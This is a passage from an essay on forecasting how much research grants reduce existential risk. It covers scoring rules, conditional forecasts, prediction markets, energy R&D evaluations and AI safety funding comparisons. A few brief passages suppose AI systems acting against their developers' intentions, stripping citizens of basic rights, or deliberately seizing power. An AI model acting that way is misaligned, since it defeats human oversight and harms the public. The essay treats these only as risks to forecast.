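Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to rank the questions by value of information, which here means how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. They report it as a percentage of the maximum, which a question would reach if its answer showed for certain whether extinction would occur. A question's value to a funder also depends on whether the answer would change a decision.

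A simple version based on the Brier score shows why the probability of the event matters as well as the size of the change. If the event has probability c, and the forecaster's risk estimate is u₁ if it happens, u₀ if it doesn't and u overall, then the share of her expected penalty that the answer would remove is:

> c(1 − c)(u₁ − u₀)² / u(1 − u)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1 percent. An event that has a 10 percent chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 4 percent scores about 1 percent. An event that would raise it to 40 percent but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening scores 0.15 percent. The second event would be far more alarming, but it is so unlikely that she will almost certainly learn nothing by waiting for it.

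One of the best questions is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will take away many people's basic powers. It resolves yes if, for example, they keep at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1 percent of the population for over a year. This question scored 3.55 percent. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and the best of the popular questions scored 0.28 percent. Questions from the interviews scored nine times as high on average among those due by 2030 and eleven times as high among later ones, but the difference for later questions was not statistically significant.

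The comparison rests on eight people who were fairly sceptical about the danger and sometimes spent no more than a minute on a forecast. The experts, most of whom put the risk above 10 percent, preferred questions about how capable AI is and whether its goals match what people want. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. A panel chosen from only one group would therefore watch for different warning signs than a panel chosen from the other. The figure of 3.55 percent is also still small. A typical forecaster in this group would expect to be almost as uncertain about 2100 after learning the answer in 2030 as before.

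Forecasts of the 2030 events can be scored in the usual way within a few years. The estimates of u₁ and u₀ can't be scored, but McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would. If a forecaster said an event would raise their estimate from 1 to 4 percent, and the event happens but their estimate stays at 1 percent, then either they learned something else in the meantime or they never believed the 4 percent estimate.

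A funder also can't assume that preventing a warning sign prevents the catastrophe, because McCaslin and colleagues did not ask for causal links. Suppose a grant for area B lowers the chance of the 10 percent event above by 0.1 percentage points. If the event adds to the danger, the grant lowers the risk of extinction by about 33 chances in a million. If the event is only a symptom of careless AI development, and the grant removes only the symptom, the risk stays the same.

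### Forecasting small losses beside large ones

A smaller version of a catastrophe is an obvious proxy for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast harm of many sizes, from six months ahead to 2100. The forecasts cover human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks, and incidents in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Each threshold for harm can be met by deaths or an equivalent loss, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The highest threshold is a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity.

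The first edition used the median of four models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts run weekly, and each model chooses its own web searches and submits a short rationale with its probabilities. On 10 September 2026 the models were more pessimistic than the human experts on the institute's panel had been in May and June, when they answered a similar question:

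| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Tim Harford, a columnist at the Financial Times, sees an advantage in forecasting losses of different sizes, because people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger risks. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its human panel about a smaller AI harm event. A funder would have good reason to distrust forecasts of catastrophe if the forecasts of smaller losses turn out to be badly calibrated by 2030. Good calibration would be a weaker reason to trust them, since someone still has to estimate how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows.

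Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing 100,000 deaths by some date, and we want to estimate the chance that it kills ten percent of humanity, which is about 8,200 times as many people. If the chance is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, it is 0.0012 percent. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, it is 0.11 percent, about 90 times higher. A few observed accidents would not be enough to show which rule is right, and neither rule would apply if the worst outcomes came about in another way, such as a deliberate seizure of power by AI systems. Using either rule again relies on the surrogate index's second assumption, with far less data to support it.

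The models' forecasts also place most of the danger later. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01 percent, but the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply about 0.29 percent a year between those dates, 29 times as much. Scoring forecasts over the next few years would therefore do little to test the one for 2050. That forecast may also be unstable. Harford, writing 13 days after the models' answers were collected, put it at less than 5 percent. If it fell by a full percentage point in that time, the change was a thousand times as large as the effect of area A in the first example.

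AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Under the condition that AI capabilities progress faster over the next six months than each model forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Because this is an ordinary conditional forecast, it doesn't show what would happen if a government or a grant changed only the speed of progress.

Another way to avoid the wait is to test AI models on the past. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and then asking it to forecast them. Researchers could score fifty-year forecasts in an afternoon, provided the training data contained nothing about the later years.

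### When grantees aim at the proxy

A proxy can predict the outcome well until someone starts paying for the proxy itself. Suppose a funder of AI safety research counts how many AI companies adopt a new safety method. In the past, companies adopted such methods after careful testing, and each adoption averted 10 microdooms, so four adoptions a year averted 40.

The funder now promises more money to researchers whose methods companies adopt. The researchers design methods that are easy to install but change little, and adoptions rise to eight a year. Under the old relation, that would avert 80 microdooms. If each of the eight averts only 4, the total is 32, and the funder has doubled the proxy while making the outcome worse. Other evidence of impact, such as citations or uptake by policymakers, will have the same problem once grants depend on it.

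This can happen without cheating, because a team with two equally good ideas will naturally choose the one that its funder can see. Luck alone can mislead a funder, even if grantees ignore the proxy. If half of the variation in proxy scores between projects comes from chance, a project that leads by 10 points has a true lead of about 5 on average.

The simplest way to discourage grantees from gaming a proxy is to pay forecasters for predicting it without paying grantees for raising it. The funder can also collect several proxies and, after the work is finished, choose at random which ones to examine closely. Neither measure helps much if applicants know that next year's grants depend on this year's proxy scores.

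### Predicting another panel's forecast

Some links in the chain have no useful proxy, so a funder can only compare people's answers about them. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that nobody can resolve. The organiser sets up two panels, keeps them apart, and pays each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other panel's median.

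An honest forecast gives her the best chance of a good score if she believes that the other panel is able, sees roughly the same evidence and is trying to be accurate, because her best guess at its median is then her best guess at the truth. Extra effort also helps her score, because careful people on the other panel will probably find the same considerations she does.

Reciprocal scoring, which pays a forecaster for predicting another panel's answer, stops rewarding her for reporting her own belief when she knows something the panel doesn't. Suppose she has seen an unpublished result and thinks that a grant would avert 20 microdooms, but expects the other panel to say 5. She earns most by answering 5, and the funder never learns of the result. Her best answer also depends on which panel she is paid to match. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, an expert paid to match the superforecasters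 would have done best to report their 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI, even if she believed the experts' 3 percent. The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions, but they asked for participants' own beliefs separately from their predictions of other groups' answers.

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that would soon resolve, to compare it with ordinary scoring. Forecasters whose pay depended on other people's answers were about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the events. The researchers then asked two separate groups of skilled forecasters how many people would die of Covid-19 under various policies, and the groups gave similar answers. Research funders want this kind of impact forecast because nobody can observe the same epidemic with and without a policy. For the same reason, the agreement can't show that the answers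 were right. Both groups read the same news and the same epidemiological models, and an error in those would have shifted both medians in the same direction.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gives a forecaster with an unusual opinion a reason to admit it. Everyone on a large panel chooses one answer from a list and predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. A person who chooses answer k receives:

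> score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of the panel that chose answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, p_j is this person's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive number that the organiser chooses. The first term is high when an answer is more common than the panel predicted. The second term penalises wrong predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

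People do best by telling the truth because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a panel is asked whether a grant would avert more than 10 microdooms. Its members know that the research behind the grant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that 70 percent of them will answer yes if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. A member who finds the research convincing thinks it is probably strong and predicts that 58 percent will answer yes. A member who finds it unconvincing predicts 42 percent. The panel's average prediction lies between the two, so both members expect their own answer to be more common than the panel predicts.

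If the research is strong, answering yes earns 0.28 and answering no loses 0.43. If it is weak, answering yes loses 0.43 and answering no earns 0.28. A person who privately thinks the answer is yes therefore expects to gain 0.07 by saying yes and to lose 0.22 by saying no.

A minority can score higher than the majority. If 30 percent of a panel think that a popular method is useless, and everyone predicted that only 10 percent would say so, each person in the minority gains ln(3), or 1.1, while each person in the majority loses 0.25. Reciprocal scoring would have pushed the minority towards the majority view.

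The proof requires a large panel whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since. It also assumes that the other members answer honestly. Existential risk researchers often start from very different beliefs, so it's doubtful that the guarantee holds for them. Scores depend only on the members' answers and their predictions of each other's answers. If a flawed simulation convinces 70 percent of the panel that a useless grant helps, they get the same scores as they would if it did help. Members also have to choose their answers from a short list, which makes the method awkward for a forecast such as 10 or 5 chances in a million.

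### Markets that settle on their own closing price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a prediction market that never needs to observe the event. Forecasters take turns to change the market's probability, each seeing what came before. After every change there is some chance that the market ends. The operator then treats the closing probability, r, as if it were the truth, and someone who had moved the market from p to q receives:

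> r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose the market stands at 30 percent and a forecaster believes the probability is 50 percent. Later participants will see her forecast and add what they know. If they are honest, she can't predict which way their information will move the market, so she expects it to close at 50 percent on average. On average, she then earns 0.087 by moving the market to 50 percent and nothing by exaggerating to 70 percent.

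But her forecast influences the closing value. If she falsely reported 70 percent and misled the others enough to raise the average close to 60, she would earn 0.17, almost twice what she would earn by telling the truth. So the design needs enough later participants with independent information to outweigh her forecast. The random ending keeps people from knowing that they are near the end, and the last few receive a flat payment because too few people come after them. Under these conditions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying if everyone else is honest.

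Forecasters have little independent information about existential risk. If twenty forecasters in a row have read the same three reports, the later ones can correct earlier forecasters' misreadings but not errors in the reports themselves. Those errors carry through to the closing price, and the forecasters who repeated them get paid.

Progress in AI shows that forecasters can share an error for years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that this summer they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, during 2026. If an organiser had scored either group against the other, both would have looked accurate. A funder can guard against this by using peer scores only for the links that nobody can observe, and by paying the same forecasters according to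 actual outcomes on the nearer links. Forecasters who share a mistaken view of AI would then at least lose money on the questions for 2030.

| Kind of question | Suitable method | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event resolves within a few years | Ordinary scores or a prediction market | Will a company adopt the method by 2029? | The event matters little for the distant risk |
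| A programme has early trial results, and older data link them to the outcome | Surrogate index | Will a school programme raise adult incomes? | The programme also works in ways the proxies miss, or the relation has changed |
| The risk is distant but has warning signs | Conditional trees | Which events by 2030 would change the forecast for 2100? | The sign is a symptom, so preventing it does not lower the risk |
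| Smaller versions of the disaster can happen first | Forecasts for losses of every size | How likely are 100,000 deaths from AI, and how likely is a global catastrophe? | The largest disasters have different causes |
| Nobody will observe the answer, and two capable panels have the same evidence | Reciprocal scoring | How many deaths would a policy prevent? | Forecasters hide private information, or both panels trust the same bad source |
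| A large panel can choose from a short list of answers | Bayesian truth serum | Would this grant avert more than 10 microdooms? | Members start from different beliefs, or share a false one |
| Many people each hold a separate piece of evidence | Self-resolving market | Would a research result still arrive in time without the grant? | Later participants add nothing new, so early errors remain |

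## Comparisons of research programmes made so far

Few organisations have turned probabilities into a ranking of research programmes. Energy research has the longest record, partly because anyone can check its outcomes, such as the price of a solar panel, within a decade or two.

### Six energy programmes with and without federal money

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how effective the Department of Energy's applied research was. In 2001 the council reviewed past research and found large commercial successes, such as better refrigerator compressors, as well as costly failures. It then evaluated programmes that were still running. *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005) tested a forecasting method on three of them, and *Phase Two* (2007) applied a refined version to six.

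Each of the six programmes had its own panel of outside experts, which met twice in late 2005. Department staff presented their goals, budgets and own estimates of the benefits. With help from a consultant, the panel then drew a decision tree, a diagram that starts with the choice to fund or not and branches into possible technical results and levels of market acceptance. The panel gave each branch a probability, estimated the benefit at the end of each path, and subtracted one total from the other:

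> value of the programme = Σ P(outcome | federal funding) × benefit − Σ P(outcome | no federal funding) × benefit

The panels made this impact forecast, in dollars, for up to three standard scenarios: a reference case with oil at 30 to 34 dollars a barrel, a case with high oil and gas prices, and a case with a tax of 100 dollars per ton of carbon.

| Programme | Cost to complete | Benefit, reference case | Benefit, high oil and gas prices | Benefit, carbon tax |
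|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid cars | $567 million | $5.9–7.2 billion | $27.5–28.2 billion | $7.3–8.5 billion |
| Power plants that turn coal into gas | $750 million | $6.4–7.8 billion | $7–47 billion | – |
| Chemical industry | $75 million | $534 million | $950 million | $550 million |
| Natural gas exploration | $140 million | $220 million | $590 million | $300 million |
| Carbon sequestration | $875 million | none | none | $3.5 billion |
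| Small generators near their users | $205 million | $57 million | $46 million | $64 million |

Some rankings depend on which scenario occurs. In the reference case, natural gas exploration returns about $1.60 per dollar and carbon sequestration returns nothing. With the carbon tax, sequestration returns $4 and gas about $2.10. The council did not say how likely each case was, so a funder has to estimate the probabilities. If the reference case and the tax were the only possibilities, sequestration would have the higher expected return once the tax had more than a 46 percent chance.

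The panels also counted benefits over different periods, up to 2025 for gas exploration and up to 2050 for hybrid cars, which favours the cars. Some panels doubted their own estimates because they lacked information about the programme.

As the National Research Council warned, these totals don't show a programme's marginal effect. The council did not calculate marginal benefits, but recommended redrawing the tree for a different budget and taking the difference.

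### How a new baseline removed nine tenths of the benefit

The council twice evaluated the carbon sequestration programme, which aimed to capture carbon dioxide from coal power plants and store it underground. The 2005 panel valued the programme at 35 billion dollars, and the 2007 panel valued it at 3.5 billion.

According to the National Research Council's *Report of the Panel on DOE's Carbon Sequestration Program*, the two panels made similar forecasts of what the technology would cost with federal support but disagreed about what would happen without it. The first panel had accepted the department's pessimistic forecast for the case without support. In the department's later calculations, capture and storage would add 10 percent to the cost of electricity if its research went ahead and 57 percent in 2017 if it didn't, a difference of 47 percentage points. The second panel's averages for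 2017 were 24 percent with the research and 28 percent without it, a difference of 4 points.

The second panel reasoned that companies would do much of the research themselves if they knew a carbon tax was coming, so federal money would bring the results forward by only about three years. It also allowed for competition from other power sources, whereas the first panel had assumed that power companies would build a fixed amount of sequestration whatever it cost. If nuclear or wind power is cheaper, companies will build that instead, and the research has no benefit. Even if they build sequestration, the benefit is only what it saves compared with the next cheapest option.

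Apart from any effect on cost, the panel expected the department's research to raise the chance that regulators and the public would allow large-scale storage from 66 percent to 77 percent. If permission made the technology worth 10 billion dollars, that 11-point increase alone would be worth 1.1 billion.

The panel concluded that the programme would repay its cost about four times over, assuming a carbon tax from 2012. The United States did not introduce one, so nobody can check the forecast.

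### Better lamps at three budgets

The lighting panel of 2005 came closest to the funder's question, because it asked for the chance of success at several budgets. The department wanted solid-state lamps (mainly LEDs) that produced 150 lumens of light per watt by 2015. Fluorescent lamps then managed about 100, and most LEDs less than 40. These were the panel's average forecasts, which the National Research Council's *Report of the Panel on Benefits of Lighting R&D* and its parent volume give:

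| Budget per year | Chance of 150 lumens per watt by 2015 | Gain per extra million dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | – |
| $25 million | 25% | 1 point |
| $50 million | 40% | 0.6 points |

The department was spending about 10 million a year on these lamps, but its goal assumed 50 million. The panel therefore gave it a one in ten chance of reaching that goal.

Panel members gave probabilities from 0 to 40 percent for a budget of 10 million dollars a year, a wider spread than the 30 points that a budget five times as large would add. Members who gave different probabilities could still have agreed on how much the larger budget would add, but the published averages and ranges don't show how often they did. The panel gave no probability for a budget of zero and instead assumed that progress would come five years later without the programme.

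The panel used its probabilities to estimate the dollar benefits of two plans that each cost $500 million in total. It estimated that spending $25 million a year for 20 years would be worth $50 billion, while spending $50 million a year for ten years would be worth only $37 billion. The National Research Council attributed this difference to a shortcut in the calculation. The panel had counted only the benefit of reaching 150 lumens per watt for the larger annual budget, but had counted the benefit of reaching 100, which was far more likely, for the smaller one.

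The panel gave the larger budget a 40 percent chance of reaching 150 lumens per watt, a 65 percent chance of reaching at least 125 and a 90 percent chance of reaching at least 100. The shortcut counted only the chance of reaching 150, so it treated results between 100 and 150 as worthless, though they had a 50 percent chance of occurring. Suppose lamps at 150, 125 and 100 lumens per watt are worth 100, 60 and 30 units. The larger budget's expected value is then 0.40 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 62.5 units, but the shortcut gives 40. Funders who ask only whether a project will meet its stated goal make the same mistake, which hurts ambitious projects most.

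### Technology costs under different research budgets

Erin Baker, Valentina Bosetti, Laura Diaz Anadon, Elena Verdolini and other researchers have asked energy experts what technologies would cost under different public research budgets. An expert might say that solar panels will cost $1.00 per watt in 2030 with the present budget and $0.80 if the budget doubles. The 20-cent difference is the expert's impact forecast.

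Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked how accurate such cost forecasts had been. They took six energy technologies, collected what experts had predicted in earlier years, and compared the predictions with actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what two simple rules would have predicted from the data available at the time:

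- Wright's law ties cost to experience. Each doubling of total production lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. At 20 percent per doubling, an eightfold increase in production lowers the cost by 49 percent.
- Moore's law ties cost to time, with the cost falling by a fixed percentage each year.

The rules' median forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and the rules' ranges contained those costs more often. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the whole energy sector was changing in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured, as governments supported new technologies and markets grew.

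A research funder can't replace the experts with the rules, because neither rule includes research spending. A funder can use Wright's law to forecast how costs will change if factories make more solar panels, but someone still has to estimate what another laboratory would add. Both rules also need a history of costs, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that analysts working on a new technology often have no source except experts. The rules are even harder to apply to AI safety and pathogen detection, because neither has a single cost to track.

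The check also tested only the predicted level of costs, not the predicted effect of a larger budget. If solar panels reach $0.40 under the present budget, the expert in the example was wrong by 60 cents, three times the saving she predicted from doubling the budget. Nobody observed costs under a doubled budget, so doubling it might still have saved 20 cents, 5 cents or nothing.

Experts' ranges were a weakness too. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with actual values falling outside the stated ranges too often. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the rules did. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini examined how the choice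 of experts and the design of the survey may affect experts' confidence.

Experts may also forecast cautiously to protect their reputations. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80 percent fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. Experts do revise their forecasts in response to events, however. After five years of falling wind-power costs, researchers repeated a survey of wind experts. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports the new forecasts for 2050 and concludes that wind might play a larger role than people had expected, though with considerable uncertainty.

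### Resilient foods against AGI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most explicit comparisons of research on catastrophic risk. It compares research and preparation for resilient foods with work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, are those that people could produce without much sunlight. Smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war, or dust from a huge volcanic eruption, could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests.

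In outline, the food half of the model is another chain:

> benefit = P(loss of harvests) × P(lasting harm | loss of harvests) × share of that harm prevented

The main danger of such a disaster is that civilisation collapses and never recovers. Few people expect it to kill everyone directly. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, an earlier version of the comparison, added other routes to lasting harm, such as a totalitarian government or AGI with worse values. It also made a deduction for moral hazard, since leaders who know that people could still eat might take greater risks. Some key inputs came from a survey of global catastrophe researchers. For AGI safety, the paper adapted an existing cost-effectiveness model.

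Denkenberger and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, so their confidence in the ranking reflects how often resilient foods ranked higher in the simulations. For the version that used the survey, the published abstract gives about 84 percent confidence for the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods. An earlier abstract gave about 86 percent.

The choice of the 100 millionth dollar matters because the paper assumes logarithmic returns. Under that assumption, if a field has spent 1 million dollars, its 100 millionth dollar does about a hundredth as much good as its next one. A ranking that holds even for the 100 millionth dollar is therefore stronger than one that holds only for the first few.

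But resilient foods could do more good than AGI safety in 84 percent of simulated cases and still do less good on average. Suppose that 10 million dollars spent on resilient foods always averted 10 microdooms, while the same sum spent on AGI safety averted 1 microdoom in 84 percent of cases and 100 in the other 16 percent. AGI safety would then avert nearly 17 microdooms on average, compared with 10 for resilient foods. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk therefore needs the averages as well as the confidence.

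The confidence also depends on the structure of the model being right. The earlier version widened the routes to lasting harm, brought in the survey and made other changes. Together these improved resilient foods about tenfold relative to AGI safety, even though one of them doubled the estimated value of AGI safety. The model multiplies its links together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. The hardest link to check is the chance of lasting harm after the loss of harvests, because no modern civilisation has been through such a loss.

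The AI inputs are out of date. The paper appeared in February 2022, before ChatGPT, and its AI model is based on one that was already in use in 2018. Updating the inputs could shift the ranking in either direction. Additional spending on AGI safety would achieve less if the field now receives much more money, but more if AGI is closer or more dangerous than the model assumed. If AGI is closer, there is also less time for a nuclear winter to happen first. Some of the same researchers used a slightly modified version of the AI model to evaluate preparations for a loss of electricity and industry, so an error in it would distort that comparison too.

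Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that works on resilient foods. A summary of the paper on ALLFED's website concludes that these foods should be a top priority for reducing existential risk. Sceptics can replace any input to the model, but its authors chose the structure and had a stake in the result.

### Eighteen AI safety proposals at three funding levels

In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, used it on 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking donations at the end of July. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance of one outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. If the donor gave nothing, others could still fund the project. The company asked about the effect of the donation because a donor's wish to give is a sign that a project is promising, which would confound a plain conditional forecast.

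The company wanted outcomes in which a named outsider takes a costly, publicly documented step that relies on the project's new work. It ordered its results by the total gain in probability from meeting the full request. Dividing each gain by the money gives a different order. The last three columns below show percentage points per 100,000 dollars for seven of the proposals:

| Proposal and outcome | Request: part, all | Chance with nothing, part, all | Total gain | First part | Remainder | Whole request |
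|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $250,000, $1 million | 39%, 54%, 70% | 31 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Evitable: two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $300,000, $1.49 million | 57%, 71%, 83% | 26 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Token taxes: an official document cites its policy memo | $100,000, $370,000 | 41%, 52%, 62% | 21 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
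| Understanding Trust: two safety organisations or researchers adopt its theoretical research | $50,000, $144,000 | 22%, 28%, 33% | 11 | 12.0 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Transluce: two leading AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $500,000, $1.96 million | 21%, 25%, 31% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its results | $20,000, $50,000 | 16%, 20%, 26% | 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
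| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $50,000, $171,000 | 78%, 79%, 81% | 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

ControlAI has the largest total gain of the 18 proposals but ranks sixth per dollar, while AI Safety Camp ties for twelfth on total gain and ranks first per dollar. In every proposal except AI Safety Camp, where the rate stays the same, the first part of the money produces more gain per dollar than the rest. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points, and the next $750,000 adds only 16. A donor who planned to give ControlAI $1 million might therefore do better to give it $250,000 and the rest to something else.

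Neither order ranks the proposals by impact, because a percentage point refers to a different outcome in each row. AI Safety Camp gains about 6.5 times as many points per dollar as ControlAI, but ControlAI would still be the better choice if the support of 250 parliamentarians were worth more than 6.5 times as much as the adoption of two results from a training camp. FutureSearch warns that its order does not show which proposals are worthier, and the donor has to judge how much each outcome is worth.

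The figures per dollar are very sensitive to error for small requests. An error of 5 points in AI Safety Camp's gain would put its rate anywhere from 10 to 30 points per 100,000 dollars, while the same error would move ControlAI's only from 2.6 to 3.6. The largest request is 58 times the smallest, yet the smallest gains slightly more, 10 points against 9. Small projects may need the money more, or the tool's output may depend more on whether funding is described as "partial" or "full" than on the number of dollars. FutureSearch could test the second explanation by describing the same sum as half of one request and all of another.

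The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants. The company advises donors to investigate further before giving, since a serious warning sign may get little attention if it hardly affects the chosen outcome.

The outcomes will be known after 2028, but they will be weak evidence of the money's effect. The forecasts imply about 5.9 successes among the 18 projects if the donor using the tool funds none of them and other donors remain free to step in, and about 8.5 if that donor meets every request in full. Even if the projects succeeded or failed independently, chance would typically move either total by nearly two. Each project will also be observed at only one funding level, and the projects that attract money may be the better ones. AI systems' good record on ordinary forecasting questions is some reason to trust the forecast chances of success, but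 much less reason to trust the forecast gains from funding.

### Uptake as a measure of research impact

FutureSearch measured uptake, meaning the use of a project's work by people outside it. Uptake is visible within a few years, and an action that takes an outsider significant effort or money is harder to produce on demand than a passing citation. Uptake is one step between funding and lower risk, so the funder still has to multiply the gain in uptake by how much that uptake reduces risk.

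That multiplication can go wrong in the same way as the first estimate for carbon sequestration. If AI companies adopt a new testing tool but would otherwise have used another team's equally good one, the new tool's uptake averts nothing. A forecasting question about uptake can resolve "yes" whether or not a substitute was available, so the funder has to ask separately what the adopters would have done instead.

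Measuring uptake also favours some kinds of work. A campaign that collects signatures produces its measured outcome directly, while a research group must find something and then persuade others to use it. A study showing that a popular safety method fails could save other researchers years, but those who quietly drop the method leave no public record. Theoretical work may need longer than two and a half years. FutureSearch left out proposals that did not fit the measure, including shared workspaces and efforts to raise public awareness.

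The threshold also affects which grants appear to help. A grant that raised ControlAI's support from 240 parliamentarians to 260 would change the outcome from failure to success, while one that raised it from 100 to 240 would count as no gain. Asking for the expected number of supporters with and without the grant would avoid this problem.

Uptake works best for comparing similar projects. Apart Research and Timaeus both do AI safety research, and the forecasts for each gave the chance that two unaffiliated groups or researchers would build on its work by 2028, though for Apart a citation could also count. Without the donor's money, the chance was 37 percent for Apart and 46 percent for Timaeus. Full funding added 22 percentage points for Apart and 3 for Timaeus. Because Timaeus already had the higher chance, its small gain suggests that the donor's money would make little difference to whether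 others use its work by then, not that its research is poor.

### Rating research areas

Funders can also ask for ratings instead of probabilities. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked specialists to rate areas of AI research by importance and tractability (how readily researchers could make progress). A rating takes seconds, so one survey can cover far more areas than a panel could model. A funder can use the results to find promising areas it had overlooked and areas where specialists disagree enough to justify a closer look.

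Ratings don't show how much better one area is than another. Suppose area A scores 5 out of 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, while area B scores 4 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 15 for A and 16 for B. But the raters may think that solving A's problem would avert 100 microdooms and solving B's would avert 40, and that the funder's money has a 1 percent chance of solving A's and a 1.5 percent chance of solving B's. The money would then avert an expected 1 microdoom in A and 0.6 in B, so A is the better choice. The scores rank B higher because they reduce a large difference in importance to a single point.

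A tractability rating also doesn't specify a sum of money or a baseline. An area can be important and tractable even when other funders already pay for everything useful in it. Nobody can score the raters for accuracy, because no later event could show that a 4 should have been a 3.

Members of the council's lighting panel worried that percentages would look too precise, and that officials would choose one programme over another because of a marginally higher number, so they first chose a scale from 1 to 5. They switched to a scale from 1 to 100 because they could not show a measurable difference between the budgets on the smaller scale.

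## Turning the forecasts into a funding decision

As in the comparison of resilient foods with AGI safety, the area that is more likely to do better can still do less good on average, so a funder has to consider how large each possible mistake would be. Suppose 10 million dollars for area A (pathogen detection) would certainly avert 10 microdooms, while the same sum for area B (AI safety) has a 90 percent chance of averting 2 and a 10 percent chance of averting 200. Choosing A when B would have been better forgoes 190 microdooms of risk reduction, while the opposite mistake forgoes only 8. Although the second mistake is nine times as likely, B averts more on average (21.8 microdooms), so a funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should choose B if the 10 percent estimate is roughly right. The averages are equal when the chance of the large effect is about 4 percent. Few forecasters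 could confidently distinguish a 4 percent chance from a 10 percent one, so that estimate deserves most of the checking.

Health economists often report the probability that the chosen option is best. In *Cost-effectiveness of switching to S-1 after fluoropyrimidine-induced hand-foot syndrome or cardiovascular toxicity* (2026), a study of bowel cancer treatments, this is the share of simulation runs in which a treatment has the highest net benefit. In *Using Genomic Information to Guide Ibrutinib Treatment Decisions in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia*, the probability was only 65 to 66 percent for the most cost-effective strategy at a threshold of £30,000. Waiting for certainty is also a choice, because patients need some treatment in the meantime.

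If an input affects both areas, a simulation has to draw it once per run and use that value for both. For example, suppose governments are equally likely to cooperate or not. If they cooperate, A averts 12 microdooms and B averts 10. If they don't, A averts 3 and B averts 2. A averts more either way, so news about governments can't change the decision. But a simulation that draws the governments' behaviour separately for each area will include impossible runs in which they cooperate on B and not on A, and A will win only 75 percent of the time. A's average lead is 1.5 microdooms in both versions, but the separate draws make it look as if news about governments could change the decision.

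### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An option can rank first because it is good or because someone overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that picking the highest estimate therefore leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. It would average 0.56 with two options and about 1.8 with 18. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

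The Bayesian correction combines the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder believed about such grants before seeing the estimate. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the corrected value is:

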